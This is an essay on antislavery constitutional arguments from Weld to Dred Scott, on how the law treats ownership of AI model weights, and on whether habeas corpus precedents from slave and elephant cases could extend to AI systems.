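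Slaveholders objected that the Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to deprive any person of life, liberty or property without due process of law. Weld answered that legislative acts had deprived the District's slaves of their liberty. If such acts counted as due process, Congress could pass another to take from the masters the liberty they held as property. If they did not, those acts were void and the Constitution had already freed the slaves.

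No law but an act of Congress had ever made a slave of anyone born in the District after 1801. A slaveholder could therefore argue that Maryland and Virginia, rather than Congress, had taken away a slave's liberty only if that slave was born earlier. Weld's argument could not apply to the slave states, though, because the Supreme Court had held in 1833 that the Fifth Amendment limits only the federal government.

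### Giddings on the army and the high seas

Joshua Giddings used the 1838 resolution against the members who had voted for it. He argued that if the federal government had no power over slavery in the states, it had no power to support slavery either. He first applied this argument to the war against the Seminole Indians of Florida, in a February 1841 speech on a bill to pay for removing them to the west (*Speeches in Congress*).

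Slaves from Georgia had escaped to the Seminoles and married among them. In an 1821 treaty the Creek Indians, from whom the Seminoles had separated, sold land to the United States, which held back $250,000 of the price to pay the Georgia owners. The owners' claims came to only $109,000, even with the slaves valued at twice their real worth. Congress also gave them the remaining $141,000 as compensation for the children the fugitives would have borne in slavery. Giddings called slavery a state institution with which the federal government could not rightfully interfere, "either to sustain or to abolish it". On that principle, the government could not use its army or its money to recover slaves.

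The *Creole* raised the harder question of which law applied on a ship. In 1840 the Senate had unanimously adopted resolutions by John C. Calhoun of South Carolina, who held that a ship on a lawful voyage stays under the jurisdiction of the country whose flag it flies. Giddings could accept this, because the *Creole* flew the flag of the United States and not of Virginia. He argued in 1842 that Virginia had given up its power over navigation to Congress when it joined the Union, so its slave code had no force on board.

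Webster had accused the captives of mutiny and murder. Giddings replied that mutiny means resisting an authority one has voluntarily accepted, as a sailor does when he signs the ship's articles, and the captives had accepted no such authority. He argued that the slave dealer's death was not murder, because the dealer had tried to force free people back into slavery. He added that the owners themselves had freed the slaves by taking them out of Virginia, and so had no loss to charge to Britain.

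The argument is consistent, but it failed outside Congress. In 1855 the umpire of a commission on British and American claims awarded the owners $110,330, reasoning that American law had sanctioned the *Creole*'s voyage. The act of 1807 on the coastwise slave trade supported him, and Giddings needed a very strict standard of positive law to answer it.

### Chase on the powers of Congress

In February 1842, a few weeks before Giddings offered his resolutions, the Cincinnati lawyer Salmon Chase wrote to him about the principle a new party should stand on. In the letter, printed in *The Life of Joshua R. Giddings*, Chase described the national government as non-slaveholding and slavery as "a creature of State law, local, not to be extended or favored". He was trying to recruit Giddings for the Liberty party, a small antislavery party he had helped organise in Ohio.

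Weld had argued that Congress could abolish slavery in the District. Chase argued that Congress could not establish it anywhere, because Congress has only the powers the Constitution grants, and none of them is a power to enslave. The Free Soil party, whose 1848 platform was largely Chase's work, declared that Congress had no more power to make a slave than to make a king.

Chase's argument goes further than the positive-law theory, under which any legislature with authority over a place could create slavery there by a clear enough statute. He accepted that slavery needs positive law, but argued that under the Constitution Congress had no authority to pass such a law.

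Chase put the argument to the Supreme Court in *Jones v. Van Zandt* (1847). John Van Zandt, an Ohio farmer, had given a ride in his wagon to slaves who had escaped from Kentucky, and their owner sued him under the Fugitive Slave Act of 1793. In his brief, *Reclamation of Fugitives from Service*, Chase attacked the act itself. He argued that the Constitution recognised only persons, and that a slave who left the jurisdiction of a slave state stopped being a slave. He also argued that the act violated the Fourth and Fifth Amendments by letting a claimant seize a person without due process.

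The fugitive slave clause was a serious obstacle because it gave a Kentucky master's title some force in Ohio. Chase treated the clause as an agreement among the states that gave Congress no power to legislate. This reading is plausible because the clause does not mention Congress, but the Court had already upheld the act in *Prigg*, and it unanimously rejected his argument. According to Milestone Documents' *Reclamation of Fugitives from Service*, his brief still became highly influential in northern politics.

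### Taney and Curtis

Ten years later the Court considered slavery in the territories. An army surgeon had taken Dred Scott to a fort in what is now Minnesota, where Congress had banned slavery in the Missouri Compromise of 1820. Scott argued that the ban had made him free.

Chief Justice Taney held the ban void. He accepted that the federal government governed the territories, but said that it did so as a trustee for the citizens of all the states and had to respect their property there. He then argued that the Constitution treated slaves like any other property, and that a law that took a man's slave merely because he had brought the slave into a territory therefore deprived him of property without due process of law. On this view, Congress's only power over slave property was to protect it.

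Taney's argument depended on the claim that the Constitution recognised property in persons. He wrote that the right of property in a slave was "distinctly and expressly affirmed" there, and he seems to have chosen the adverbs deliberately. If he had written only that the framers took slavery for granted, a lawyer could have replied, as Spooner did about acts of Parliament, that taking slavery for granted does not create it. An express affirmation in the Constitution would be positive law throughout the nation.

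Taney relied on two clauses, neither of which expressly affirms a right of property in slaves. The summary at the head of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dred Scott v. Sandford* describes the people in them as human beings whom others could morally buy and sell "as articles of property", but the clauses themselves refer only to "persons". One barred Congress until 1808 from prohibiting the importation of such persons as the existing states thought proper to admit. The other concerns a person held to service in one state "under the Laws thereof". Both clauses refer to the choices or laws of particular states.

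Justice Benjamin Curtis emphasized this in his dissent. He wrote that slavery, "being contrary to natural right, is created only by municipal law", and that this could be inferred from the Constitution as well as from the agreement of all writers. The Bill of Rights Institute's *Excerpts From Majority and Dissenting Opinions* reprints the passage. Curtis also quoted Story's sentence from *Prigg*.

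Curtis then asked which law would govern a slave in a territory. Virginia and Louisiana had different rules on whether a slave was land or movable goods, what a master could do to him and who inherited him. If the Constitution let a Virginian and a Louisianan each hold slaves in Minnesota, some municipal law had to settle these questions there, and the Constitution supplied none. He thought it more reasonable to conclude that slaves were property only to the extent that a state's law made them so, and that an owner lost that property when he settled permanently where no such law existed.

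This is the strongest argument in either opinion, and Taney had no good answer to it. A territorial legislature could have written a slave code, but slavery there would then have depended on local law.

Curtis did not accept Chase's position. The Constitution lets Congress make "all needful Rules and Regulations" for the territories, and Curtis said it would take "something more than theoretical reasoning" to persuade him that "all" did not mean all. He counted eight occasions between 1789 and 1848 on which Congress had excluded slavery from a territory and six on which it had organised a territory and let slavery continue. He took both series as evidence of a single broad power. On his reading, Congress could ban slavery in Minnesota but could also have permitted it.

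Abraham Lincoln saw a danger to the free states in Taney's claim that the Constitution expressly affirms a right of property in slaves. In his 1858 debates with Stephen Douglas, he pointed out that no state law can destroy a right that the Constitution expressly affirms. If Taney was right, the Court might next decide that Illinois could not exclude slavery either. Lincoln argued that Taney was wrong because the Constitution does not expressly affirm that right anywhere.

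### The platform of 1860

The Republican party nominated Lincoln in 1860 on a platform that rejected Taney's position. In its seventh plank, which the American Presidency Project reprints, the party called it a "dangerous political heresy" to claim that the Constitution "of its own force" carried slavery into the territories. Shaw and Harris had used the same phrase in Latin, *proprio vigore*, when they denied that one state's law operated in another.

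In the eighth plank the Republicans declared freedom to be the "normal condition" of all the national territory. They quoted the due process clause and denied that Congress, a territorial legislature or any individual could "give legal existence to slavery" in a territory. The party thus applied Mansfield's default for England to the American West, but went further, as Chase had done, by denying that anyone could change the default while the land remained a territory.

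Taney and the Republicans both relied on the Fifth Amendment's due process clause. Taney thought a ban on slavery deprived the master of property, while the Republicans thought that permitting slavery deprived the slave of liberty. The words "due process of law" don't settle which is right. The answer depends, as it had in the Lemmons' case, on whether the slave counts as a person with a claim of his own.

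In another plank of the platform, the Republicans promised to preserve each state's right to control its own domestic institutions, which everyone understood to mean slavery. They did not call for abolition in the District of Columbia, though Weld had argued for it 22 years earlier.

### Did the framers keep property in persons out of the Constitution?

Historians still disagree about whether the Republicans or Taney understood the framers better. Abolitionists disagreed about the framers too. After Madison's notes of the 1787 Convention appeared in 1840, William Lloyd Garrison, editor of the antislavery newspaper *The Liberator*, searched them for evidence of a bargain with slaveholders. He concluded that the Constitution was "a covenant with death, and an agreement with hell". According to La Vie des idées (2019), most recent historians, including Paul Finkelman, David Waldstreicher and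 George Van Cleve, more or less share Garrison's interpretation.

Sean Wilentz challenged them in *No Property in Man* (2018). According to the Kirk Center's favourable review of the book, he accepts that the framers made compromises that strengthened the slaveholders, but argues that his opponents have misread important debates in the Convention. His best evidence is Madison's own record of saying, in August 1787, that it was wrong "to admit in the Constitution the idea that there could be property in men". The delegates were debating whether Congress could tax imported slaves, and some feared that a duty would class people as merchandise. According to the Claremont Review of Books, the Constitution's final text refers to slaves as "persons" throughout.

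Another drafting change supports Wilentz. The fugitive clause at first covered a person "legally held to service". According to Madison's notes, the delegates replaced "legally" with "under the laws thereof" because some thought "legally" might suggest that slavery was legal in a moral sense. This is very close to the distinction between natural right and municipal law that Somerset's lawyers had drawn 15 years earlier.

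Finkelman points to what slaveholders gained. The three-fifths clause gave them extra seats in the House and extra votes for President. The Convention also protected the African slave trade for 20 years and gave masters a new right to recover runaways. Charles Cotesworth Pinckney, a delegate, told South Carolina's legislature in 1788 that he and his colleagues had made the best terms they could for the security of slave property. Finkelman also has a different explanation for why the word "slave" is missing. James Iredell told North Carolina's ratifying convention that northern delegates had scruples about the word, so its absence may show embarrassment rather than principle. Waldstreicher likewise argues that the framers avoided naming slavery while building it into the structure of government. He counts six of the Constitution's 84 clauses as directly concerned with slaves and their owners.

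The historian Nicholas Guyatt, reviewing Wilentz for the New York Review of Books in 2019, noted that Wilentz admits that slaveholding interests triumphed at Philadelphia "in several respects". In a passage reprinted as Bunk's *How Proslavery Was the Constitution?*, Guyatt defends the framers on different grounds, arguing that in 1787 the cotton gin had not yet been invented and white Americans could still believe that slavery was on its way out. The historian James Oakes took Wilentz's side, and the two replied to Guyatt in Wilentz, Oakes and Guyatt's exchange on *No Property in Man* (2019). Oakes argues in his own books that Republicans drew a practical plan from the antislavery reading of the Constitution, which was to surround the slave states with free territory until they gave up slavery.

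The two sides are partly answering different questions. Finkelman and Waldstreicher show that the Constitution helped slaveholders, and Wilentz largely concedes this. He shows that the framers avoided calling people property in it, which his critics can explain but not deny. Wilentz's point is the one that matters for the positive-law theory, under which a master's right exists only if some law created it in the place where he claims it. The Constitution created no such right for a master in Minnesota. But its wording did not stop Congress from treating slaves as property, and in 1798 Congress taxed them along with land and houses. Taney was wrong that the Constitution affirmed property in slaves, and Chase had to infer that it barred Congress from recognising such property.

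### What the argument could free

The argument had little success in court. Van Zandt lost, the *Creole* owners received compensation, and Scott remained a slave under the Court's judgment. The argument succeeded after elections gave its supporters control of Congress. In April 1862 Congress abolished slavery in the District of Columbia, paying loyal owners up to $300 for each slave, and in June it banned slavery in the territories.

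Those two acts covered every place on land where only national law applied, and they freed few people. Of the nearly four million slaves counted in the 1860 census, about 3,200 lived in the District and the territories. The rest lived in states whose slave laws Giddings, Chase and Lincoln had all accepted as valid. Early in March 1861, after seven states had seceded, Congress approved a constitutional amendment that would have permanently barred federal interference with slavery in the states. Lincoln said in his inaugural address that he had no objection to it, since he thought the Constitution already implied as much. Too few states ratified it.

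Despite that concession, the argument still threatened slaveholders. A Republican editorial of the time, reprinted in the American Historical Association's *The Era of Liberty*, looked forward to placing slavery "in the process of ultimate extinction" by returning the government to the founders' policy. Southern leaders believed this might work, and many gave Lincoln's election as their reason for leaving the Union. Nobody can know whether slavery would have died out if surrounded by free territory, because the war came first.

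Lincoln based the Emancipation Proclamation of January 1863 on his powers as commander in chief, and it did not apply to the slave states that had stayed in the Union. One of these was Kentucky, whose highest court had written in *Rankin v. Lydia* that the master's right had no foundation in the law of nature. Masters there went on holding slaves under Kentucky law until the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery throughout the country in December 1865.

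## What a company owns when it owns an AI system

Until the Thirteenth Amendment, one body of state law made a Kentucky slaveholder an owner, but no single law does the same for a company that builds an AI system. The American chapter of Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, explains that no standalone intellectual property right covers an AI system in the United States. The company instead has separate rights in the system's parts, and these rights differ in what they forbid and whom they bind.

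### The layers of ownership

| What the company has | Law behind the right | What the right forbids | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Ordinary law of movable goods | Taking, damaging or using the machines without permission | Everyone |
| Source code | Copyright | Copying or adapting the code | Everyone, except someone who writes similar code independently |
| Model weights | Doubtful, and different in each country | Depends on the country | Often only people who promised secrecy or took the file improperly |
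| Training data | Copyright, mostly other people's | Copying the works, or an original selection of them | Everyone, including the AI company |
| Inventions | Patent | Making, using or selling the invention | Everyone in the country that granted it, even an independent inventor |
| Secrets | Trade secret law | Acquiring the secret improperly, or using or disclosing it in breach of confidence | The wrongdoer, and anyone who knowingly takes the secret from him |
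| Promises by users, staff and cloud providers | Contract | Whatever the other side promised not to do | Only the people who made the promise |

People usually use "ownership" to mean a right that strangers must respect. A company that buys its chips owns them in this sense, just as Mrs Lemmon owned her watch. But many AI companies rent their chips. The cloud provider then owns the disks that hold the weights, and the company has only the provider's promise to keep the file safe and return it.

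Programmers write the source code, so copyright covers it, but the code is worth little without the weights. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, point out that the software for running a set of weights is fairly simple and interchangeable. Anyone who has the weights can run them with different code.

A company can be liable to copyright holders for how it obtained or used its training data. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a California court held that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, the American defence that excuses some unauthorised copying, but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. The case led to a settlement of about $1.5 billion, according to Chambers. In September 2026 an appeals court upheld a ruling that the AI company Ross Intelligence had infringed copyright by training its legal research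 service on Thomson Reuters material (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026)).

A patent is the strongest right in the table because it binds even people who had the same idea independently. In exchange, the company must publish how its invention works, which is a problem if it wants to keep its training methods secret. American courts do not allow patents on bare numbers, so a company might patent a training technique but not the weights.

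### Why the weights are the hard case

Training usually starts with random numbers as the model's weights. A program runs examples through the model, measures how far its answers are from the desired ones, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this a great many times. Engineers choose the data, the model's design and the measure of error, but nobody chooses the value of any particular weight.

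American copyright requires a human author. The Copyright Office compares someone who writes a prompt for an image generator to a client who gives instructions to a commissioned artist, because the machine decides how to carry them out. Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, think the same reasoning excludes a model's weights from copyright. They also argue that copyright does not cover a procedure or method of operation, and that the weights are in effect the procedure by which the model turns inputs into outputs.

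The best objection to these arguments against copyright in model weights comes from ordinary software. Copyright protects a program even in object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, although no programmer chose each digit. Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiler produces object code by translating text that a person wrote, and no one wrote such text for the weights. This seems right. A company could reply that it deliberately shapes its model's behaviour, as some plainly do. But it would then be claiming authorship of the behaviour rather than the weights, and it would still have to overcome the second argument.

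Chambers reports that no American court had squarely recognised copyright in model weights by mid-2026, and considers it unlikely that such copyright exists. Companies therefore rely on trade secret law and contract. Under federal law and the law of most states, information is a trade secret if it has economic value because others do not generally know it, and if its holder takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. Weights can easily meet both conditions.

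### One file under several laws

Suppose a company keeps identical copies of a weights file in California, London and Paris. In California it probably has only a trade secret.

In Britain the company may also own a copyright in the system. Since 1988 British law has protected works that a computer generates without a human author, for 50 years, and has treated whoever made the necessary arrangements as the author. For an AI system, that is most likely the company that organised the training. But a work must also be original, which courts now usually take to mean that it is the author's own intellectual creation, and it is hard to see how a work without a human author could pass that test. *Whose AI Is It Anyway?* (Chiruvolu, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports that the British government proposed abolishing this kind of copyright in March 2026, on the ground that copyright exists to reward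 human creativity. If Parliament agrees, it will remove a right that exists only by statute.

In Paris the company might have a database right. Under a 1996 European directive, this right lasts 15 years and belongs to anyone based in the European Union who invests substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents of a database. The holder can forbid others to extract or reuse a substantial part of those contents. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* argues that weights could qualify. The EU's Court of Justice reads the word "database" broadly enough to include a topographical map, and a weights file is a collection of separate numbers that a computer can look up one by one.

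The EU's database right is hard to apply to a model's weights for two reasons. First, the items in a database must keep their informative value when separated, and a single weight means nothing outside its file. Second, the investment must go into collecting material that already exists, not into creating it. The British Horseracing Board lost on this point in 2004, when the Court of Justice held that the cost of drawing up lists of runners did not count. A Wolters Kluwer post argues that training only organises information already present in the data. This is not very convincing, because the Board could have said much the same about its lists, which named horses that already existed. Even if the argument succeeded, the right would go to a company based in the EU, such as Mistral in Paris, and not to OpenAI in San Francisco.

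Britain has also changed its general law of property. English law traditionally divided personal property into things in possession, such as a horse or a watch, and things in action, such as a debt or a company share, which the owner can enjoy only by enforcing a legal right. Digital assets such as bitcoin fit neither class well. The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act became law on 2 December 2025 and provides that a thing can be the object of property rights even if it belongs to neither class.

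The Act leaves the courts to decide which things qualify. The Law Commission, which proposed it, gave weight to whether one person's use of a thing prevents another's. Only one person at a time can control a particular bitcoin, but any number of people can hold perfect copies of the same weights file. English judges have also been reluctant to treat information as property. In 1979 they held that a student who sneaked a look at an exam paper had not stolen the information in it. The Act therefore removes one objection to property in weights without giving anyone title to them.

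### Whether the weights contain other people's works

Courts have also had to decide whether a weights file infringes the rights of the people whose works were used to train the model. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London in January 2023 over Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from written descriptions. Getty claimed that Stability had trained the first version on 12 million items from Getty's websites (CMS's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2026)). Getty dropped its claim about training during the trial in June 2025 because it had no evidence that Stability had trained the model in Britain (Tobitt 2025).

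Getty's remaining claim was that the finished model was itself an infringing copy. British law forbids people to import or deal in an "article" that they know to be one. On 4 November 2025 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected the claim. She accepted that an article can be intangible, but held that it must be a copy or contain one. Barry Sookman (2025), a Canadian lawyer, reprints the passage in which she found that Stable Diffusion's weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy". She thought it irrelevant that Stability had copied the images to train the model.

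In December the High Court gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026) announced the hearing in the Court of Appeal.

One week after the London judgment, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI. GEMA, the society that collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, had sued over the lyrics of nine songs, which ChatGPT reproduced in answer to simple prompts. The court concluded that training had left the lyrics "reproducibly fixed" in the model's parameters (translated in Taylor Wessing, 2025). It held that this was legally copying, regardless of how memorisation works in detail. European law allows people to copy works to analyse them, but the court did not extend that exception to memorisation (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*). It ordered OpenAI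 to stop storing the lyrics on any infrastructure in Germany. The case is now before the Munich appeal court, according to HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*.

The Munich court took the same view in July 2026, when GEMA won damages from Suno, an American company whose model generates music (Rath, *Klage der Gema*, 2026). The judges compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which is still a copy of the original even though it discards some of the data (The Freelance, *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright*, 2026).

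The London and Munich rulings of 2025 do conflict, but more narrowly than The Decoder suggests in describing them as directly contradictory. In London, Getty argued that a model could be an infringing copy without containing any copy, and lost. In Munich, GEMA argued that OpenAI's models did contain copies, and the models reproduced the lyrics when prompted. A judge could consistently accept both results. Smith's general description of the weights as purely the product of learned patterns is hard to reconcile with the Munich ruling, because a pattern precise enough to reproduce a lyric word for word is, for a songwriter's purposes, a copy.

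If the Munich court is right, a songwriter may have a better claim in Germany to part of GPT-4o's weights than OpenAI does. Henderson and Lemley imagine a developer that makes its model memorise works the developer owns, then asserts copyright in the weights because they contain those works. OpenAI could claim copyright in the weights only by an argument of this kind. GEMA makes the same argument about the lyrics, so using it would weaken OpenAI's defence against such lawsuits.

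### Licences with no right behind them

Some companies publish their weights for anyone to download, under a licence that sets conditions. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* warns businesses not to confuse these licences with open-source ones, which are standardised and grant broad rights. Open-weight licences are often custom-written, and they may limit commercial use or forbid using the model to build a competitor.

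An ordinary software licence depends on copyright. Copying the program would otherwise be infringement, and the licence permits it on certain conditions. The owner can sue for infringement if a licensee copies the program after breaking one of those conditions, or if a stranger copies it without ever seeing the licence. If there is no copyright in the weights, copying them needs no permission, and the licence is only a promise that binds those who made it. Henderson and Lemley note that people regularly re-upload models with the licence terms changed or left out, and someone who downloads such a copy has made no promise to the owner.

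Even a contract that restricts copying may be unenforceable in an American court. Contract law is state law, and the federal Copyright Act overrides state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. Federal appeal courts disagree about whether a contract can create such a right. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), one held that a simple two-party contract is not equivalent to copyright, and many courts follow it. In 2022, another ruled against Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, which had accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms of use. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court held that it could not use a contract to obtain what was in substance a copyright.

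The social media company X sued a firm that collected public posts from its site. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a California judge held that if X could impose the same unnegotiated terms on hundreds of millions of users, it would have "its own private copyright system" over posts that belonged to other people.

An AI company's terms of use are much more like X's than like a bargain between two firms. Its agreements with employees and cloud providers are safer, because each concerns a particular relationship of trust and does not set rules for the public. Henderson and Lemley also think that rules against harmful uses may fare better than rules against competition. By 2025 they knew of no developer that had sued for damages or an injunction to enforce such terms, although people broke them constantly.

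They mostly welcome this weakness because private terms can discourage research and competition, and they would prefer that legislatures decide which uses of AI to forbid. They admit that it also leaves developers with fewer ways to stop people from misusing their models.

### Holding without owning

Legal title to the weights matters little while a company keeps them to itself. ChatGPT customers send text to OpenAI's machines and get text back. The weights stay on those machines, so customers cannot copy them, and OpenAI does not need a court to declare them its property. Giddings distinguished between holding and owning in 1842, when he said that only whips and chains held the captives on a slave ship. A company can hold its weights by encrypting them and giving only a few employees access, whatever the local law on title.

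The law still helps such a company in two ways. Statutes against computer intrusion punish someone who breaks into its machines, and they do not require the company to prove that it owns the files there. Trade secret law lets it sue the intruder or a disloyal employee, but trade secret protection depends on the company's precautions. A company that leaves its weights where anyone can download them has no secret to protect, although it would still own a watch it left on a park bench.

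Secrecy does not protect a company against a rival who reaches a similar result honestly. Someone can put many questions to a model and train another model on the answers, a method called distillation. Researchers have recovered the exact values of certain layers of a closed model from its outputs. Trade secret law allows this kind of reverse engineering, so companies prohibit it in their terms of use, but American courts disagree about whether a contract can forbid it.

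### After a leak

Secrecy gives a company little protection for its model weights once they leak, as Meta found in 2023. That February it gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them for anyone to download. Meta sent takedown notices under American copyright law to sites that hosted copies. Henderson and Lemley report that it gave up as the copies multiplied and recipients began to contest the notices. They think Meta probably had no copyright in the weights.

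A company in Meta's position can still sue the person who leaked the file, for breach of contract and for misusing a trade secret. It can probably also sue a competitor who knowingly took the file from the leaker while few others had it. Its claims against everyone else weaken as the file spreads. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court lifted an order against a man who had posted code for unlocking DVDs. The code revealed a trade secret, but so many other sites carried it by the time of the order that the secret probably no longer existed.

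Once the file has leaked, an American company probably has no right it can enforce against strangers. In Britain, a company might still have copyright in the file as a computer-generated work, though that claim is doubtful, and a company based in the European Union could try the database right. Either right would let the company sue someone who had never dealt with it and had no idea where the file came from.

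A company whose weights leak can still run its own copy and charge for access. It loses only the power to exclude others from using the weights. A master whose slave escaped also lost the slave's labour, and he needed a court or a slave catcher to get it back.

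## When the law is silent, is an AI system free or owned?

When Meta lost control of its first Llama model in 2023, American law probably gave it no right in the weights that it could enforce against strangers. Steuart was in much the same position in 1772, because English law gave him no power over Somerset that Mansfield would enforce. But Somerset left the court at liberty, while the leaked model became a file that anyone could download, alter or delete.

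The outcomes differ because Somerset was already a legal person, meaning someone or something the law treats as able to hold rights and duties. English judges accepted that a man held in chains on the Thames could complain of it. Somerset therefore still had a claim of his own after Steuart's failed, while the model had none after Meta's failed, because the law classes AI systems as objects. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) found that AI systems are classed this way everywhere the law has ruled on the matter.

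### Two presumptions

Mansfield's rule is a presumption of freedom. If a judge finds no law that lets a master hold a person, he must let the person go. AI systems come under a presumption of thinghood. Whatever the law has not recognised as a person is a thing, and people may hold, use or destroy it unless some law stops them. Steuart's lawyer proposed nearly the same default for Somerset.

A thing can have no owner. In *Pierson v. Post* (1805), a New York court held that a hunter who had only chased a wild fox did not own it, so another man could kill and take it. The fox was free only in the sense that nobody had caught it. The law's silence about a thing can therefore leave it with whoever possesses it or open for anyone to take, but that silence cannot give the thing a right to liberty.

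Suppose a lawyer in a country with no AI legislation asks for habeas corpus on behalf of a chatbot. She argues, as Hargrave did for Somerset, that no law allows the company to hold it. But no law specifically allows the company to hold its spreadsheets either, so her argument would apply to them too. Because the law is equally silent about both, she has to show that the chatbot differs from a spreadsheet in some way that gives it a claim to liberty.

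Lawyers called slavery odious because it takes away a natural liberty, and it is hard to say what natural liberty a chatbot would have. Knowles had to chain Somerset to keep him aboard, but if a company releases a model by no longer running it, the model does nothing.

An AI system's inability to look after itself is relevant, but it does not settle whether the system is free. The child Med could not look after herself in Boston either, and she was still free there. Shaw did not have to explain why she counted as a person, since Massachusetts law protected every human being who entered the state. A lawyer for a chatbot would need some other ground for calling it a person, such as evidence that it can suffer.

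Mississippi's judges also presumed that a black person was a slave, which put the burden of proof on the person whose freedom was in dispute. The presumption of thinghood has the same form, and some people will suspect that it serves the same purpose. But nobody in Mississippi honestly doubted that slaves could feel pain or want to leave, whereas the facts about AI systems are uncertain. The comparison is still a good reason not to let owners be the only judges of the evidence.

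### The elephant in the Bronx Zoo

Courts have come closest to this problem in suits for animals. For more than a decade the Nonhuman Rights Project, an American campaign group, has sought habeas corpus for chimpanzees and elephants, and *Somerset* is one of the precedents its supporters use. Anestal, in *Chimpanzees in Court*, discusses *Somerset* as an application of the writ to "non-persons". The group itself concedes that the law presumes animals to be owned rather than free. In its *In the matter of a Petition for a Common Law Writ of Habeas Corpus* (2017), a Connecticut elephant case, it gave its mission as changing the status of some animals from things to persons.

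The Nonhuman Rights Project's best-known client was Happy, an Asian elephant who had lived at the Bronx Zoo for about 45 years. The zoo housed her apart from its only other elephant because the two were hostile. In 2018 the group asked a court to move her to a sanctuary. It did not claim that the zoo had broken any elephant-care law, and the zoo did not seriously dispute that elephants are self-aware, solve problems and feel strong emotions. New York's highest court, which had freed the Lemmons' slaves in 1860, ruled against her five to two in June 2022.

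Chief Judge Janet DiFiore, in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Breheny*, wrote that the writ of habeas corpus protects humans "because they are humans with certain fundamental liberty rights recognized by law". She thought animals could not have such rights because they cannot bear legal duties. Corporations are legal persons, but they do bear duties, and nobody can hold one in custody. The group wanted Happy, an elephant, moved from one enclosure to another, and she took this as an admission that Happy had no right to liberty. She also feared that extending the writ to animals would disrupt farming, medical research and pet ownership, and thought that such a change should come from the legislature.

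DiFiore complained that the dissenters had identified no "recognizable source" for an elephant's right to be free. Mansfield had instead required the master to show a legal source for his power over the slave. DiFiore could reverse that burden only because she had already decided that Happy, the elephant, was not the kind of being that is free by default.

Judge Rowan Wilson wrote the longer dissent. He began with Ota Benga, a Mbuti man from Central Africa whom the same zoo exhibited in its monkey house in 1906. Wilson said that whether Happy was a person was irrelevant. He argued that judges had used habeas corpus to free slaves when the law regarded them as chattels, and he relied on *Somerset* and the Lemmons' case to show that courts can grant the writ before existing law recognizes a right to freedom.

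This misreads both cases. Somerset was a chattel under Virginia's law, but Mansfield held that no English law gave his master the power to carry him off. New York had abolished slavery long before the Lemmons landed. The captives in both cases were human beings in a place whose law gave their masters no power to hold them, so no judge had to turn a thing into a person. Wilson also cited *Pierson v. Post* for its remark that wild animals have "natural liberty", which in that case meant only that nobody owned them yet.

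His other examples are better. In 1774 Mansfield had to decide who should have custody of Anne Bissell, a six-year-old whose mother had fled from a cruel husband. The common law favoured the father, but Mansfield sent her to a school where both parents could visit, because he thought that was best for her. So a court can use the writ to move someone from one kind of care to another, and DiFiore was wrong to treat the request for a sanctuary as a concession. This would matter for an AI system too, because "releasing" one could only mean putting someone else in charge of running it.

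Wilson also had a good answer on duties, which was that infants have rights but bear no duties. DiFiore replied that humans as a species can accept duties, but Wilson pointed out that members of a species cannot bind one another to a social contract without consent. The argument from duties is an odd one to rely on if AI systems are the next to be considered for rights, because a system that keeps to a contract and follows written rules comes closer to bearing duties than any elephant does, though it has no money to pay damages. The test that Wilson borrowed from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, whether a being can suffer, favours the elephant, since nobody doubts that elephants suffer.

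Even Wilson did not offer Happy a presumption of freedom. He would have let a judge weigh her interest in leaving against the value of her captivity to the zoo and to society. Mansfield knew how much a general ruling could cost the slaveowners, but he did not weigh that cost in his decision.

Judge Jenny Rivera, the other dissenter, came nearer to the positive-law theory. She argued that any autonomous being has the right to be free, even without legislation. She went further than Mansfield in saying that the legislature could not take that right away, much as Spooner had doubted that any statute could make slavery lawful. She called DiFiore's reasoning about humans and rights "question begging in its purest form". Her criticism is logically fair, because the majority never said what about human beings gives them liberty. But Rivera did not clearly define "autonomous", and a judge would need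 a clear definition to decide whether a program that pursues goals for days without supervision is autonomous in her sense.

The zoo in *Breheny* could also cite more law than Steuart could, since New York bans the use of elephants in entertainment but exempts accredited zoos. Hargrave would have replied that a law that assumes captivity does not authorise it, but the court never reached that argument.

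### The suits that followed

Other states have followed New York. In January 2025 the Colorado Supreme Court unanimously refused habeas corpus for five elephants at a zoo in Colorado Springs. It held that the state's habeas corpus statute covers only persons and that an elephant is not one, however sophisticated its mind. Duane Morris' *Nonhuman Rights Project Loses Another “Personhood” Case* (2025) reports that Michigan's appeal court refused the writ to seven chimpanzees in October 2025. Hawaii's appeal court rejected an elephant suit in a six-page opinion in January 2026. A lawyer's blog post, *Hawaii Court of Appeals Elephants Are Not Persons* (2026), argues that even six pages was far too long.

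In Connecticut the campaigners relied on another slave case, *Jackson v. Bulloch* (1837), which freed Nancy Jackson after a Georgian brought her to Hartford. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Petition for Certification* (2020) asked the state's highest court to find that the decision entitled the group to sue on behalf of an elephant named Minnie. The argument has the same flaw as Wilson's use of *Somerset*. Someone could sue for Nancy Jackson because Connecticut already regarded her as a human being who might be held unlawfully.

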